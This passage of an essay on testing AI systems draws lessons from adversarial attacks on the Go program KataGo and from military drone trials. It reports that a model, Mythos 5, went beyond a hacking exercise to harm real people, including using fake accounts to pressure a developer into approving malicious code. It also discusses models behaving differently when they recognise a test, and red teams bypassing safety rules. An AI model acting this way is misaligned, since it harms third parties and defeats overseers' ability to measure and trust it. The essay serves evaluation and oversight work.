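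The ring attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions before each move, a superhuman setting. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time.

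KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against a retrained version. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching more positions per move, which normally makes it harder to beat. A tester who reused the old attacker without training it further would have concluded that the repair worked.

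Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was later versions of KataGo, which had been trained much more on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker to find a weakness in KataGo, then training KataGo against that attacker. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

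| Defence | New attacker | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's retraining, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's retraining, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
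| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, and some of the new attackers did badly when the defender searched further. The attacker that had won 81 percent of its games won only 4 percent when its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker had taken less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its opponent. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, but that no defence stopped an attacker that could keep learning.

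*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable. No public result appears to show a top Go program that newly trained attackers cannot beat.

### Why playing strength did not predict the result

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent had the same habits and blind spots. A good player has little reason to aim for the ring positions, and KataGo rarely had to judge them correctly. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because changing the type of network did not remove it, but they have not proved this.

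A rating based on ordinary games is an average over the opponents a program happens to meet, while an attacker looks for the opponent that does best against the program. If one opponent in 1,000 had used the ring attack and always won, KataGo's overall win rate would have fallen by at most a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

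In Go, the attacker could practise against a perfect copy of its opponent, an advantage a Russian jamming crew rarely has. But it could only place stones or pass, while an enemy in the field can do almost anything. If a known weakness cannot be fixed even in a program that beats every human at such a narrow game, a good average score is poor evidence of how a drone or a chatbot will perform against determined opponents.

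### Outside attackers and models that recognise a test

Two parties can undermine a test of an AI model. One is an outside attacker, who tries to make the model do something its developer forbids, such as help with a crime. This closely resembles the military cases, because the attacker studies the defence and changes methods, much as Russian jammers did with Excalibur. The paper *Position* (2025) notes that defences usually respond to particular attacks and do not typically resist others.

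An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discussed the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one of its tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

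A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audits used a narrower measure, counting transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. He objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

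How much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test matters more than how often it recognises one. If it behaves the same way in tests and in real use, recognising tests does not distort the results. But suppose it misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percent of cases, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 percent figure.

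An AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which no drone in these cases did. The HX-2's guidance software could not, because it had no way of representing whether a flight was a trial at Munster or an attack near Pokrovsk. The nearest parallel is the Aquila's crews, who knew when the stand-in air defences had left Fort Hood and changed how they flew. Testers could have prevented this by not telling the crews, but a capable model can infer a test from small signs in the task.

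A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

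In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated could do the same after release.

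### Who scores the test, and which version they score

Lockheed's part in scoring the Aquila is a good argument for independent scoring, and AI developers have an even larger role in testing their own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation to require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

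One of Anthropic's own investigations shows why outside review helps. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

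Independent evaluators can still reach unsound conclusions, as GAO found with the American services' own test agencies. Evaluators who need a company's permission for access may also hesitate to offend it. They should at least be free to publish a disagreement. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they recognised tests more often. A buyer who read only one of the two assessments would not know that the explanation was disputed.

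Evaluators also need to test the version that people will use. Ukraine reportedly received HX-2s without some of their software, and an AI model can change just as much under the same name. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview a month after the model's announcement. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. Weaknesses also change between versions. Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained against one version of KataGo could fail against another.

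A released product includes more than the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Hacking tests usually run without these filters, which is the right way to learn what the model can do. Testers then have to repeat the attacks with the filters on to learn what the public could make it do. Repeating every test after every small update would be too slow, so a developer might run a short fixed set each time and the full tests after a larger change.

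A developer may start using an AI system internally before releasing it to the public. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, describes how the company introduced a 24-hour period of alignment tests before letting staff use the model in tools that act on their behalf. A day may be enough to catch frequent faults, but it leaves testers who attack the model little time to learn from failed attempts.

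### Opposing teams with a stated budget

The Go experiments strongly support letting an opposing team adapt, since new attacks beat every defence that had stopped the known ones. But a team with unlimited time will probably get through any defence, so the team's success is not a useful result by itself. Testers should also report what access the team had, how long it worked and how much computing power it used.

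The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how long the institute's red teams needed to find a general way around each model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. Every system tested was still vulnerable. The increase is a real improvement, but it measures the time the first person needs to find a method. If that person publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort.

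As with the drones in the Pentagon's Gauntlets, testers can use a fixed set of attacks to compare companies fairly, and a separate adaptive attack on each model to see how long its defences last.

To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, researchers have to make it more or less likely to believe it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. An opposing team cannot settle this question. The methods are imperfect, since changing the model's internal activity may affect its behaviour in other ways. Even a rough estimate of the size and direction of the effect would be more useful than another count of how often the model mentions a test.

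Realistic tests of agents that can use the internet need boundaries, just as jamming tests near airliners do. The four cases Anthropic found happened because a misconfigured exercise gave models internet access after they had been told they had none. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Testing on a sealed copy of a network is safer, but it may give the model more signs that the situation is artificial.

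### Restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing so they could look for weaknesses in their own products. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* because it gave the industry time to prepare.

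Although Project Glasswing looks like low-rate production, it was mainly meant to repair other companies' software before attackers had a similar tool. Its success would therefore not prove the model ready for the public. Hunter's first batch, by contrast, was supposed to help the Pentagon learn about Hunter itself.

The partners also wanted the model to work, so they had little reason to spend weeks trying to defeat its safety rules, as a criminal might. Months of trouble-free use by such partners would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would handle hostile users, just as KataGo's years of ordinary games were weak evidence of how it would handle opponents trying to exploit its flaws.

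In June, Anthropic offered two related models. According to mythos.one, the public version, Fable 5, passes high-risk requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 lifts some of these restrictions for trusted partners. Separating users this way is more precise than a single decision to release or withhold a model. It depends on filters that recognise dangerous requests and checks that keep impostors out of the trusted group, so an opposing team should attack both.

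In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he attributed the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment, not to any incident. Because the model did not exist yet, this is more like postponing the development of a new drone than stopping an order.

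When a company voluntarily delays a model, its competitors can keep training and releasing theirs, a problem the Pentagon did not face with Hunter. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers may then move to rivals with weaker safeguards. This is a reason to apply the same rules to every company, not to train or release a model before its safeguards are ready.

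### Testing again, and deciding when to withdraw

Some faults are too rare to find reliably before release. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 10 percent chance of exposing the fault, but a million uses a day would produce about ten failures. Attackers also keep looking for weaknesses after release, so old test results become less informative even if the model stays the same.

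The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main form of control. It recommends staged release, live monitoring, incident procedures and repeated authorisation. Repeated authorisation is the most demanding, because a company would have to justify keeping a model available rather than leave it available until someone proves it unsafe.

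Monitoring can reveal problems that tests did not cover, such as a new method of attack. But AISI's work suggests that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, so a lack of alarms is not enough to show that nothing is wrong. New attacks by an opposing team every few months would provide separate evidence.

A bad result after release will have little effect if nobody has agreed what should follow. An AI company could set limits in advance for withdrawing a model, as Congress did for the Aquila's production money. A rule to withdraw any model whose safeguards an opposing team can bypass would be too strict, since it would have removed every system in the British report. A more workable rule would consider both how much effort the bypass takes and how much harm it could cause. For example, the company could withdraw a function if a team with ordinary access can use it to obtain seriously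 dangerous help within a set number of hours.

Someone outside the company should control the criteria, since the Aquila's testers adjusted their counting rules after seeing the results. The criteria also should not depend only on how the model behaves in tests it can recognise. Real incidents and attacks by people who use the model in the normal way are harder for it to distinguish from ordinary use.

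An AI service may be easier to withdraw than a drone. Britain had to keep flying Watchkeeper because it had no replacement, but an AI company can send some or all requests to an older model, as already happens with risky requests to Fable 5. Customers would get worse performance but could keep working. The company would still lose money, so it should set the rule for withdrawal before many customers depend on the new model.

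### Where the comparison with drones fails

A jammer protects only the area around it, and its signal can reveal its position to an enemy, whereas a method for defeating an AI model can spread in a message and work on every copy of that model at once. Some methods also work on other models. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Human players have since beaten several more programs with the same idea.

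Developers can copy an AI system at almost no cost, which also helps testers. The Navy judged the Tomahawk missile after four flights, partly because each flight was expensive and dangerous. An AI developer can run thousands of copies through a test overnight, so small samples are much harder to excuse. However, a large sample of easy or recognisable tests has the same defects as a small one.

Repairs to an AI model can also reach users faster than repairs to a drone. Anduril took well over a year to get a redesigned Ghost to Ukraine, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user in one step. This makes it more reasonable to release a model with minor faults. But a quick repair does not help someone whose data an attacker has already stolen, and it may stop only the attack that prompted it, as KataGo's did.

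A developer loses all of these advantages if it publishes a model's weights. An army can ground its drones or put them in storage, as the Pentagon did with most of its Hunters, but a developer can't recall weights that other people have copied. Users can keep running the old version after the developer has fixed the model, and they can remove safeguards that would have stayed in place on the company's computers. Theft has much the same effect, and Amodei gave better protection of the weights as one of the main reasons for delaying Anthropic's next model.

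Publishing a model's weights helps outside researchers test it. KataGo's developers had released its networks from every stage of training, which helped Wang and colleagues find a weakness that years of play had missed. A developer can get part of that benefit by giving outside researchers extensive access before publishing the weights. If it publishes them at once, the researchers may find the same weaknesses, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.
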